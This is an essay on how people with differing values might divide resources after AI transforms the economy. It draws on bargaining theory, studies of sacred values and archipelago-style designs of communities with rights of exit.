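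The favourite cause need not be altruistic, as with the person who collects galaxies. Forethought estimates that billionaires have a combined wealth of about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. At a 5% return, their wealth would yield $800 billion a year, so they give about 6% of that income. Forethought treats this as weak evidence that greater wealth will not make people much more altruistic. The low rate of giving is weaker evidence about whether the wants of the rich run out, because billionaires may be spending or saving the rest for other aims that have no natural limit.

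Some wants depend on having more than other people. Economists call the things that satisfy them positional goods, and growth cannot let more people come first. In a study published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 staff, faculty and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. They asked people to choose between having twice as much as everyone else and having double that amount while everyone else had even more. For income, 48% chose the smaller amount that put them ahead of others, Harvard Magazine reported.

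The answers varied with the good. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, collects the findings. In the 1998 study, attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods, and holiday time was the least. In a 2005 study by the same researchers, health and safety were among the least positional. This is encouraging for Drexler, because better health and safety are among the first things people hope to get from abundance. The 2005 respondents also made positional choices more often about public goods than about private ones, which is less encouraging if the parties are states.

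*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that such surveys mislead and that people's actual choices show an interest in real income rather than rank. Hypothetical answers from one school are also a weak basis for predicting what governments will do. The question asked people to give up only a doubling of income, worth ln 2 = 0.69 in logarithmic utility. Someone who would forgo that to stay ahead might not risk a thousandfold increase for the same reason.

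Even a moderate concern for rank changes the threshold for grabbing, however. If a party gives equal weight to the logarithm of its holdings and the logarithm of their ratio to the other party's holdings, its threshold after thousandfold growth is 29% instead of 8%. A party that cares only about the ratio gains nothing from equal growth, so it would take any chance of pulling ahead that put only the growth at risk. Drexler's main suggestion is to let everyone keep their present rank while they all become richer. This may satisfy people who fear falling behind, but it offers nothing to those who want to rise, and it preserves today's inequalities.

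Drexler concedes more about the desire for power over others. A ruler who wants obedience cannot get it from asteroids or cheap energy, and people who become rich enough to live independently may be harder to rule. Someone who wants such power could therefore lose from an outcome that makes everyone secure, even if that person also becomes a thousand times richer.

Growth cannot multiply some of the things people dispute, such as a holy site claimed by two religious groups. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a lottery as the standard answer to such conflicts but notes that nobody has specified how to set one up and enforce it. The same difficulty arises when conservationists want to leave one surviving wild valley alone and welfarists want to manage the animals in it. A richer society could pay for a second valley elsewhere, but that would settle the dispute only if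 one group accepted it in place of the first.

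## Giving each set of values the resources it wants most

Two groups can both gain without any increase in total resources, as long as they want different parts of them. Suppose one valley has rare birds and large mammals, while another has mostly rabbits and rats, which breed fast and usually die young. Conservationists value the first valley at 80 and the second at 20. Welfarists see more suffering to prevent in the second valley, so they value the first at 20 and the second at 80. Splitting each valley in half gives each group 50, but if each group takes the valley it prefers, both get 80.

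Forethought's division of the galaxies works the same way. Most people can get nearly everything they want from the Milky Way. The minority who are total utilitarians take the other galaxies, and giving up the Milky Way is a tiny loss to them. Forethought compares this minority to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. The collector owns very little of the world's wealth but can buy most of these coins, because their owners would rather have the money.

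Groups can also trade when they have different preferences about timing or risk. Some may want resources soon, to help people alive today, while others are content to wait. Some may be more willing than others to claim a distant galaxy that aliens might already have settled.

Forethought calls two sets of values resource-compatible if the same total resources can almost fully satisfy both. One way to do this is sorting, in which each side takes the part it values most. Another is a hybrid good, a single use of resources that serves both sides. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. If each side considers that society 90% as good as its own ideal, both do better than under an even split, which would give each 50%. Tomasik suggests a hybrid good for the dispute over wild animals. Lifelike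 robot animals that cannot suffer might satisfy any ecologists who mainly want the spectacle of wildlife.

Values that look alike can be harder to reconcile than values that look very different. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, and no act of worship serves both. Either of them could more easily strike a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

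### What the two sides would agree to

*Stratified Utopia*, the October 2025 LessWrong essay that proposed nested shells around Earth, works through the mathematics of sorting. It distinguishes mundane values, such as raising children or enjoying weekends, from exotic ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Many people hold both kinds. Human-scale quantities of resources are enough to satisfy mundane values, but more resources would always further exotic ones.

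Let *x* be the share of near resources that goes to exotic values and *y* the share of far resources. The essay assigns these utilities to the mundane and exotic sides:

- *U*ₘ = 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)
- *U*ₑ = *x* + 100*y*

Each side therefore values one region 100 times as much as the other.

| Division | *x* | *y* | Mundane | Exotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split of both regions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
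| Full sorting | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting the wrong way round | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the two sides move from the even split to full sorting, the mundane side gives up far resources worth 0.5 to it and receives near resources worth 50, a gain of 49.5. The exotic side gains the same amount by trading its near resources for far ones.

Economists have several rules for predicting or recommending a bargain, and the essay applies two of them. Both start from the no-deal outcome, which the essay takes to be the even split. The mathematician John Nash's rule picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Under full sorting, each side gains 49.5, so the product is about 2,450. If the exotic side also took 1% of the near resources, its gain would rise to 49.51, but the other side's would fall to 48.5 and the product to about 2,401.

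Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, based on the most each side could gain if the other got only its no-deal utility. Here that maximum gain is 49.995 for both sides. Under the rule, both sides get the same fraction of their maximum gain, and that fraction is as large as possible. Full sorting gives each side 99% of its maximum, and no other division does as well for both.

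Neither rule depends on comparing one side's happiness with the other's, since doubling all of one side's utilities would not change the result of either rule. The two rules agree here partly because the example is symmetrical. Suppose the exotic side cares more about Earth and values the near resources at 50 instead of 1. The even split now gives it 75, so it gains only 25 from full sorting, while the mundane side still gains 49.5. Nash's rule still leads to full sorting. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule adds about 16% of the near resources to the exotic side's share, so that each side gains about 33. The parties would then have to agree on a rule, and on what each of them starts with, before they could agree on a division.

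### When both sides want the same thing

The gain disappears if the exotic side wants the same things as the mundane side. Its utility is then 100*x* + *y*, and the two utilities add up to 101 under every division. An even split gives both sides 50.5, and any division that gives one side more gives the other that much less.

Between these extremes, the gain depends on how strongly each side prefers its own region. If each side values its favourite region *k* times as much as the other region, full sorting gives it *k*/(*k* + 1) of the value it would get from owning both. That share is 99% when *k* is 100, 91% when *k* is 10 and 67% when *k* is 2. When *k* is 1, it is 50%, no better than an even split.

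This is why Forethought expects little from trade between groups that have linear returns and care equally about all times and places. Each group wants every galaxy, but for a different use. A hybrid good could still help them, but if each side's best use of matter is very specific, a compromise is unlikely to give either side much more than it would get from using half the resources its own way.

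Forethought also notes that the timing of the bargain matters, because the wants people still have once they are rich may be linear. An early deal could give many people most of what they want by securing them a good life, while a later one could be harder to reach.

### How likely is a sorted future?

*Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of this outcome at about 5%. It reaches that figure by multiplying rough probabilities for four premises.

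| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division happens | 50% |
| They still want different resources at that time | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

The product is 5.06%. Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier premises being true, and the essay calls the multiplication naive.

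To support the first premise, the essay argues that a market, a negotiation, an AI carrying out CEV, and an autocrat with mixed values would all tend to give each set of values the resources it wants most. It argues that war would too, because each side would spend its strength defending what it values most. A reader replied that war would more likely end with the winner taking everything. This seems right if the exotic side wins, because it also has some use for Earth and there may be nobody able to stop it.

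The second premise fails if one set of values dominates, or if people build an AI with exotic aims that competes for the stars. The third fails if mundane values expand, for example if people who want to outrank their neighbours start claiming galaxies. The essay answers that people display wealth through expensive things rather than heavy ones, and that land near Earth would be scarce and expensive. It takes more seriously the possibility that someone tells an AI to make as much money as possible, since the AI would then compete for distant resources its owner has no use for.

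According to the essay, the fourth premise is the least certain. An agreement made today might not bind the parties' distant successors, and a group that gives up the far galaxies may later want them. The division is more likely to last if resources are easier to defend than to seize.

The two sides could also divide time instead of space. Mundane values might govern the whole cosmos for a million years and exotic values everything after that. Exotic values would seem to lose little, because they give all periods equal weight and trillions of years would remain. But many people with ordinary aims care about their distant descendants and about places they hold sacred, and both would eventually pass to the other side. In the essay's example, someone arrives to announce that the time is up and that the inhabitants must become hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.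 Dividing space requires no such handover, and people already have long experience with borders.

The essay's borders would also block information. Without these "firewalls", it argues, beings in the outer shells could change the inner ones by offering trades, making arguments or merely letting people know they exist. But with the firewalls, people near Earth might lead worse lives than they could have had elsewhere and never find out. The essay proposes moving them outwards when they die, if they would endorse this on reflection, though someone who would have chosen to leave at twenty would still have to wait until death.

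### Who gets the far galaxies?

People with exotic values also disagree among themselves. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (2026) models this disagreement to ask how many people should hold power after AI transforms the economy. It divides powerholders into three types:

- "Bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings.
- "Rivals" also have linear returns but want something incompatible, such as untouched space or endless copies of themselves.
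- "Easygoers" have diminishing returns and care mostly about the Milky Way.

In the model, someone auctions off space. Easygoers bid up prices nearby, which leaves the far galaxies cheap, and the other two types, bodhisattvas and rivals, divide them. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals with equal average wealth, the bodhisattvas get *B*/(*R* + *B*) of the far galaxies. That share counts as the value of the future because the model assumes that the bodhisattvas are right about what is good.

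If a fraction *p* of people are bodhisattvas and a fraction *q* are rivals, the expected share with *N* randomly chosen powerholders is *p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)^*N*]. The bracketed term is the chance that the group includes at least one person who wants the far galaxies. The results below assume that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival.

| Number of powerholders | Expected share for bodhisattvas |
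|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% |

Adding powerholders helps at first because each one might be the first bodhisattva. Beyond about 100,000 powerholders, adding more only makes the result less variable. Nobody knows the true fractions, and Forethought roughly estimates that bodhisattvas make up anywhere from one person in four to one in a million. Because of this uncertainty, Forethought expects the benefit of adding powerholders to continue up to somewhere between 100,000 and a million.

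A larger group is also more likely to include someone willing and able to destroy a great deal of value. If one such person could ruin everything, Forethought estimates that adding people would stop helping at about 10,000. Taking several such models together, it puts the best number between 10,000 and a million, but suspects the true figure is higher because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power. It concludes that preventing coups by small groups is especially important.

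The assumption that powerholders are chosen at random is weak, as Forethought acknowledges, because people who seize power together tend to think alike. If 1,000 conspirators were only as varied as ten strangers, the bodhisattvas' expected share of the far galaxies would be 0.1% instead of 9%. The result also depends heavily on how common rivals are. If one powerholder in ten were a rival and one in 10,000 a bodhisattva, the bodhisattvas' expected share would be only about 0.1%, however many people held power.

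Someone who doesn't share the bodhisattvas' values will instead see a model in which easygoers get nearly everything they want, while bodhisattvas and rivals split what is left. The auction resolves the dispute between easygoers and everyone else, but the two groups with linear wants are still dividing a constant total, so one can gain only if the other loses.

### Bargaining through AI representatives

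Many worthwhile trades never happen because finding partners, negotiating and enforcing the terms cost too much. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap, people could use private deals to settle conflicts over problems such as pollution. *The Coasean Singularity?* argues that AI agents could greatly reduce these costs. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, expects such agents to negotiate and verify agreements for people.

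Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* describes how this might work if everyone had a personal AI agent that knew their preferences in detail and advocated for them. If a child has asthma, the family's agent could charge diesel lorries a high price to enter their street, and each lorry's agent would decide whether to pay or take another route.

Krier also proposes ways to deal with hold-outs like the third village in the lighthouse example. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner would privately state the lowest payment they would accept, and software would combine the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that because everyone would receive the same price, homeowners would gain nothing by overstating their minimum and might prevent the deal. This is not quite right if every owner must consent, because the highest stated minimum then sets the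 price for all. As a further safeguard, Krier proposes charging each person a recurring fee based on the price they claim.

That fee would work badly in value disputes. A conservationist who would refuse any sum to see a species redesigned cannot truthfully name a price, and a high enough fee would force everyone but the rich to give up such a refusal. For some matters of community value, Krier would instead give everyone an equal vote. This protects the poor from being outbid, but it lets a majority settle the dispute.

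Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI bargaining with real people and goods. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated without further human help. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including the purchase of a snowboard identical to the one the buyer already had.

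Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people had its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. People who had Haiku didn't notice that they were doing worse. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and people who had Opus rated theirs at 4.05.

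In a bargain over galaxies, a group with a weaker representative could lose far more in the same way and still consider the result fair. Household goods are also an easy test, because people expect things like bicycles to have a price. Making bargaining easier helps people find trades that already exist, but it doesn't help groups whose wants leave no room for a trade. If people find an offer of payment insulting, a negotiator that keeps making offers could make the dispute worse.

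### Holy sites and other sacred goods

*Stratified Utopia* counts religious attachment to places such as Jerusalem and Mecca as a reason to think mundane values will stay near Earth, since a believer won't accept a copy of Jerusalem in another galaxy. But when two groups revere the same place, neither will accept a copy. In a reply to a reader, its author concedes that Jerusalem's Temple Mount raises this problem. Some people would grieve if no Jewish temple ever stood there again, and others would grieve if anyone demolished the Al-Aqsa Mosque to build one.

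The natural suggestion is to compensate whichever side gives way. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested how people react to such offers by surveying 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed compromise on the issues in question. Some also rejected any trade, however much it would benefit their people. This group, whom Ginges and colleagues classed as moral absolutists, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees.

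Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In the experiment with settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank. The second version added a payment from the United States to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. The third replaced the money with a symbolic concession, in which the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return. In the students' basic version, Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. The second version added a payment of $1,000 a year for ten years to each Palestinian family, and the third replaced the money with a symbolic concession, in which Israel would formally renounce its sacred claim to the West Bank.

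The added benefits reduced opposition among non-absolutists who opposed the compromise, but increased anger and support for violence among absolutists. This happened even when the extra benefit was a life of peace and prosperity rather than cash.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. The odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half, as did the odds that a refugee would report joy at news of a suicide attack. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by about three quarters. The concessions didn't make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so greater confidence can't explain these effects. In interviews in 2006, a Hamas spokesman wanted an Israeli apology for 1948 before negotiating over the right of return, and a retired Israeli general wanted recognition of Israel as a Jewish state before making a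 deal.

The participants were parties to a real conflict, which makes this stronger evidence than laboratory studies of American students. But the deals were imagined, and people may respond differently to real ones. Ginges and colleagues also compared only deals with and without a given benefit, so we can't tell from their results whether a thousandfold increase in wealth would change anyone's mind. Atran reports in an article published by Library of Social Science (2016) that his conclusions about material offers also draw on research with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. A later paper, *What Sustains Wars*, warns that trying to buy off committed fighters could backfire.

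These findings count against using a single scale of utility for every bargain. In the *Stratified Utopia* formulas, enough of one resource always makes up for the loss of another. But an absolutist may trade one sacred claim for another and still refuse any amount of money. *Reframing Sacred Values* considers how negotiators can redescribe such disputes to make agreement possible. An AI representative would need to learn which of its owner's values have no price before it makes or invites offers.

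### Drawing lots and taking turns

When two groups want the same indivisible thing, they can draw lots. Suppose a temple site is worth 100 to either group if it has sole possession and only 20 if they split it, because neither can build a full temple on half the site. A fair lottery is worth 50 to each, so both prefer it to a split. But the loser of the draw gets nothing. If it has a 30% chance of seizing the site and the attempt would do it 20 worth of harm, the attempt is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10, and it will break the agreement. A lottery therefore needs someone strong enough to enforce the result.

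Taking turns gives both sides a reason to cooperate, because a group that refuses to leave may lose its next turn. People of two faiths can pray in one building at different hours. This fails when one side's use destroys what the other values, as when one group wants to demolish a mosque that the other wants to pray in. In a disputed valley, contraceptives given to the deer would wear off before the conservationists' turn. But if the welfarists altered the wolves' genes to stop them hunting, the change would last into the conservationists' turn. A workable rule would have to forbid changes that the next group cannot undo, and some groups care most about making those changes.

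Ginges and colleagues did not test lotteries or turn-taking. Absolutists might find either as offensive as an offer of money, because both treat the rival claim as equal to their own. The results for symbolic concessions suggest that absolutists would be more likely to accept a lottery or turn-taking if each side first renounced its claim to sole possession, so that both visibly gave up something sacred. If the sides won't do this, the site stays with whoever controls it now.

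## Separate communities that people may leave

Disputes about how to live are often easier to handle than a dispute over one temple site, because people who disagree can live in different places. The temple dispute ends only when somebody gives way, shares the site or loses a drawing of lots. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick works out what would happen if people could move apart without any difficulty or expense, then asks how much of the result would hold in the real world.

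### Worlds that anyone may leave

In Nozick's thought experiment, a person can create a world and its inhabitants by imagining them. The inhabitants have the same power, so each can stay or leave for a world of their own. Nozick calls a world with this freedom an association, and a world that some people are not allowed to leave an "east-berlin". An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another stable association that they would rather join.

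A tyrant can't hold together a world that people may leave, because his subjects would do better in an identical world without him. An association is stable only if no group of its members would all be better off on their own. People who are useful to others can expect good terms. Suppose a doctor would be worth 100 to any of several towns. If one town offers her 60, another gains by offering 70, and the bidding continues until she gets about 100. Nozick infers that members of a stable association each receive what they contribute, unless they all accept some other principle, such as equal shares, and he adds that the principle they accept might be atrocious.

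The model does not guarantee that any stable association exists. For example, Nozick considers communities whose total utility is the square of their membership. If the members share equally, each gets 10 in a community of ten and 100 in a community of a hundred, so people keep leaving for larger communities. Someone could also imagine slaves who want nothing more than to live in his world and so would never leave. Nozick therefore forbids people to design inhabitants whom they know will prefer the world made for them.

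He lists four ways in which the real world differs from the model:

- Nobody can create the neighbours they want, so a community may never find enough members.
- Communities affect one another and need some way to settle their conflicts.
- Finding out about other communities and moving to them is costly.
- Some communities may try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

His practical proposal, which he calls the framework, is a society of many communities. People can reshape or leave their community, and join another if its members accept them. A central authority stops communities from invading one another and enforces the right to leave. The framework is libertarian, but its communities need not be. A kibbutz may require equal sharing without exemptions, and other communities may ban books or regulate sex.

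The difficulty of moving weakens the model's main conclusion. Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that real people may stay because moving is too expensive or because someone forces them to, so a community's survival does not prove that its members think it the best one available. Suppose a woman values life in her community at 60 and life in another at 80, but the burden of moving would reduce the value of the second by 30. Moving would then be worth only 50 to her, so she stays, and she has no reason to leave unless the value of life in her own community falls below 50.

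Leaving a community gets harder the longer someone has lived there. Nozick concedes that "don't join" is a better answer to an unhappy member than "leave", because someone who has spent decades in a place has friends and roots there. He suggests that people who join a community could demand a contract that compensates them for any later change in its rules, and use the money to move, but people born in the community never had the chance to negotiate such terms.

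### Alexander's Archipelago

Alexander reached a similar design starting from a different problem. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, he examines the liberal rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. If harm means only violence and theft, the rule does not cover real effects of culture, such as advertisements that lead people to smoke. But if harm includes indirect harms, every faction can claim that its opponents damage society, and the fight over whose values to enforce begins again. Alexander wants something that works like religious freedom, which lets Catholics and Protestants live in peace without first deciding who is right.

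In his story, a wizard reveals an empty archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Conservatives start communities that allow only wholesome films, followers of Ayn Rand start ones with no business regulation, and people who want to lose weight start ones that ban leaving open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. Most communities have a charter that sets out their ideals and form of government, from direct democracy to absolute monarchy. People choose among communities instead of voting on one set of rules for everyone, so nobody has to win an argument about the right way to live.

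A common government, UniGov, handles what the communities cannot settle separately. It forbids war, and every community contributes to an army to stop invasions. UniGov also uses this army against externalities, such as carbon emissions from one community that threaten to destroy another. It lets each community decide how much outside information to admit, so nobody may broadcast to people who want to avoid certain media or bring televisions to people who have given up modern technology.

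UniGov's most important task is to protect people's ability to leave their communities. Anyone who reaches one of its embassies gets a free ticket to another community, and any city that tries to stop them faces destruction. Alexander gives the example of a girl born in a conservative Christian community who turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian. Since a child may be too young or too frightened to know that she can leave, UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing. Its teachers also give every child a class about the other communities and tell them how to reach the nearest official who can help. The list of communities begins with the capital, which admits everyone, and ends with an offer of a ship for anyone who can gather enough people to found a new one.

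Free movement creates a problem with taxes. Parents could move to a community with excellent schools and high taxes, then leave once their children had grown up. Communities can turn away people who are obviously doing this, and UniGov can charge those who leave a higher tax. Alexander suggests that the money might go to UniGov rather than to the old community, so that a lesbian who leaves a community that oppressed her does not have to fund it. But she would still pay the higher tax unless UniGov could distinguish people escaping oppression from people taking advantage of the system.

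The compulsory class also conflicts with each community's control over information. Alexander wants it to give a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world". Parents who think children should learn their own faith thoroughly before hearing about others may regard the class as brainwashing. The design makes progress by narrowing a dispute about how everyone should live to one about a single course, but the common government still has to decide what that course teaches.

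### Kukathas asks less of communities

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas used the same image eleven years before Alexander's post. *The Liberal Archipelago* (Kukathas, 2003) describes a free society as a set of competing and overlapping jurisdictions with no hierarchy among them. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) explains that in this metaphor the liberal society is the sea and the associations are islands. People may move between islands, but the islands may be as illiberal as their members will accept.

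Kukathas bases his argument on toleration and conscience. He thinks that people suffer when others force them to act against their conscience, and that attempts to impose a common culture lead to violence. He gives much less weight to autonomy, the ability to examine and choose one's way of life. His example is a Muslim fisherman in the Malaysian state of Kelantan who knows little of the world beyond his village but has a family, friends, a skill he is proud of and a religion that gives his life meaning. This man may have more interest in avoiding challenges to his beliefs than in facing them.

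*Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) explains that Kukathas prohibits slavery and physical coercion but does not require a community to educate its members for life elsewhere or tell them that they can leave. He imagines Fatima, a wife and mother who accepts her role in her village. Kukathas considers her free as long as nobody would stop her from leaving, even if she doesn't know that she can leave. He admits that his position leaves children at the mercy of their groups, and that practices such as female genital mutilation could continue. That is hard to reconcile with a ban on physical coercion, since a small child cannot consent to the procedure.

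The three designs differ most in what they do for people who have not yet decided to leave.

| | Nozick | Alexander | Kukathas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with leaving | A central authority enforces the right | Free transport, and severe punishment for obstruction | No duty to help |
| Children | Must learn of alternatives, by means still to be settled | Compulsory class and strict laws on child-rearing | Their parents and community decide |
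| People nobody admits | No guaranteed place | The capital takes them | No guaranteed place |

### What a usable right requires

Baccarini and Perhat answer the story of Fatima with one about Meliha, who lives in a similar village and hates it. She considers its treatment of women outrageous, but she stays because she believes women live this way everywhere. Nobody coerces her, yet she lives against her conscience, and Kukathas wanted people to have the right to leave so that they would not have to. Even if someone told her about other places, she would still have to survive the journey and then, without education or useful skills, live among strangers. So to use a right to leave, people need somewhere to go, the means to get there and start again, and knowledge of the alternatives. They must also be able to compare those alternatives, which a frightened child or a thoroughly indoctrinated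 adult may be unable to do.

Kukathas can reply that every choice means giving something up. An employer who raises a worker's pay makes it more expensive to quit, and nobody thinks that wrong. Baccarini and Perhat answer that Meliha's community has deliberately made all her alternatives miserable. They also point out that people everywhere use hunger, pain and imprisonment as punishments, so there is wide agreement on what makes a life bad, even if cultures disagree about what makes a life decent.

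Economists had argued that no market could reveal how much people want public goods such as parks, because everyone gains by understating their interest and letting others pay. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout answered that people reveal what they want when they choose a town. His model assumes almost ideal conditions for moving.

For example, suppose a park costs 30 per household, whatever the size of the town. Of 200 households, half value the park at 50 and half at 10. If all 200 live in one town and build the park, the first hundred gain 20 each and the others lose 20 each, so the net gain is zero. If they sort themselves into a town with a park and a town without one, the first hundred still gain 20 each and nobody loses. Officials don't have to ask households how much they value a park.

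Tiebout assumed that households can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, and live on income, such as dividends, that does not tie them to a job. He also assumed that no town's services help or harm another town, and that each town has a best size and tries to reach it. These assumptions exclude most of the obstacles Meliha faces.

Spencer Banzhaf and Randall Walsh tested the idea in *Do People Vote with Their Feet?* (2008). They divided urban California into circular neighbourhoods half a mile across and compared how their populations changed between 1990 and 2000 as toxic emissions from nearby factories rose or fell. If people choose where to live by what a place offers, neighbourhoods where the air has become cleaner should gain residents. A large improvement should also raise average incomes there, because richer households will pay more for clean air.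 The results strongly supported the view that households vote with their feet.

Alexander, by contrast, has the impression that hardly any Americans move for political reasons, although they can go to Canada or to any of fifty states with different laws. This is compatible with the Californian evidence, because a family that crosses a city for cleaner air keeps the jobs, friends and language it might lose by changing countries. Nearly everyone also wants clean air, so moves to get it are weak evidence of whether people would move to live by different values. Alexander treats Archipelago as an ideal to compare societies with, and expects online subcultures to come closer to it than new countries will.

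### Children and closed communities

The best-known legal case about children's ability to leave a community is *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Amish parents kept their 14- and 15-year-olds out of school after eighth grade because they believed that high school would draw them away from their faith and way of life. The US Supreme Court ruled for the parents. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the court had weighed the parents' religious freedom against the state's interest without asking what the children wanted. He wrote that a child might hope to become a pianist or an oceanographer, and that the parents' decision could prevent that.

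The parents have reasons besides a wish for control. Every upbringing rules out some ways of life, and a child who keeps every option open may never belong wholeheartedly to a tradition. Some communities may even depend on exit being hard. A reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, argues that the Amish and Hasidic Jews keep their communities close by making it so hard to leave that most members won't. If that is right, a common government that makes leaving easy will help unhappy members but may break up the community that the others value.

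Bader argues that a government that only prevents coercion is compatible with every kind of community, whereas any further rule about what communities may be like excludes someone's ideal. Alexander's laws for children are such rules. But the case for separate communities rests on people choosing them, and if children never learn of other ways to live, their staying is no evidence that they prefer their own. Protecting children therefore means giving up some neutrality, because parents who want a completely closed community cannot have one.

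Nozick recognized the difficulty but did not resolve it. He wrote that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but that their community might think it important to keep them from knowing about a sexually free community a hundred miles away.

### Women and dissenters

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people with the most reason to leave a group are often the least able to. In many patriarchal groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, and learn to put the wishes of others before their own. Being less able to leave also gives them less influence if they stay, because leaders have reason to listen to members who might go. A group may therefore change its rules to please young men who could leave, and ignore its women.

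Alexander expects that the option to leave will restrain oppressors, because a factory owner whose workers can move to a communally owned factory will have to treat them better. Okin's argument implies that this protects only people who can credibly threaten to leave. She also objected that many women want to keep their family and religion but change how they are treated within them. For these women, leaving means losing much of what they were trying to improve.

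Kukathas argues against outside intervention by pointing to the state's long record of harmful interference in minority groups. Norton agrees about the record but thinks it justifies caution rather than a complete ban on intervention. He would let associations discriminate and restrict speech, but would require that everyone get an education and have some other way to make a living. If parents refuse medical care that their child needs, he would have the state remove the child. Baccarini and Perhat go further and prefer an ordinary liberal state, whose constitution protects basic rights within every group. People could still form illiberal communities, but they could not complain when the state taught their neighbours or children how to live elsewhere.

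### People with no money and people nobody wants

People given a free ticket out of a community still have to pay for a home elsewhere. This matters most where the community owns everything jointly, because someone who has worked there for thirty years may leave with nothing. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a claim by two Hutterites, members of a Christian group that holds property in common, who had sued for a share of their colony's assets after it expelled them.

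Paying every leaver a full share would instead put those who stay at risk. If a hundred people jointly own a farm worth $10 million and twenty leave at once, the remaining members must raise $2 million and may have to sell a fifth of the land. Nozick raises this issue too. He also asks about people whose education the community paid for on condition that they would work there, and about those who leave dependants or unpunished crimes behind. He predicts only that the rules will be complicated. A smaller payment, enough to live on for a year or two, would protect leavers at less risk to those who stay.

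The right to leave a community is also useless to someone whom no other community will admit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* treats the right to exit and the right to exclude as separate parts of the same freedom. In Nozick's model, an association admits someone only if its members gain. A disabled man who would add 10 to a community and need care worth 30 would get no offers, unless some community admitted people on another principle.

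Prejudice can have the same effect even when everyone acts within the law. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) gives the hypothetical example of white residents who privately agree to shun a family and any white person who refuses to join in. Nobody uses force, and each resident exercises only the ordinary freedom to choose their associates. But the arrangement resembles apartheid and can sustain itself indefinitely, and the family has no practical way to escape the group's influence.

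Alexander's open capital guarantees everyone at least one place to go, but people whom all other communities reject have no choice except to live under whatever rules the capital adopts. The capital could also become poor if it took in everyone who needed care while its most productive residents left. When he discusses racial separatism, Alexander proposes taxing richer communities to support poorer ones, and the capital would probably need such support too. But the common government would then need much more power and money than one that only keeps the peace, and its members would have to agree on how much each community owes.

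### A universe for each person

Many of these difficulties arise because communities need land and willing members. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes an arrangement that needs neither. He thinks merging everyone's values would sacrifice somebody's interests, so he would have superintelligent AI systems give each person a simulated universe that adapts to their wishes. One user could be a king and another could seek danger and hardship. The other characters would behave like people but have no experiences, so a user could rule as a tyrant without hurting anyone.

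This removes the first obstacle on Nozick's list, since users can have whatever neighbours they like. No community can refuse them entry. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of such simulations. Users could also undo actions they regretted. Some problems remain in what Yampolskiy calls base reality, the physical world that contains the computers. An AI would have to allocate resources among the simulations, and some users might try to sabotage other users' simulations.

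Yampolskiy claims that the arrangement is strictly better for everyone except people who want others to get less of what they want. This overlooks people who have good reasons to care about the real world. A conservationist who wants a living forest gains nothing from a perfect imitation of one. Most parents would not accept a convincing copy of their daughter as a replacement. Someone who wants to reduce animal suffering does not help any real animals by living in a simulation where animals feel no pain.

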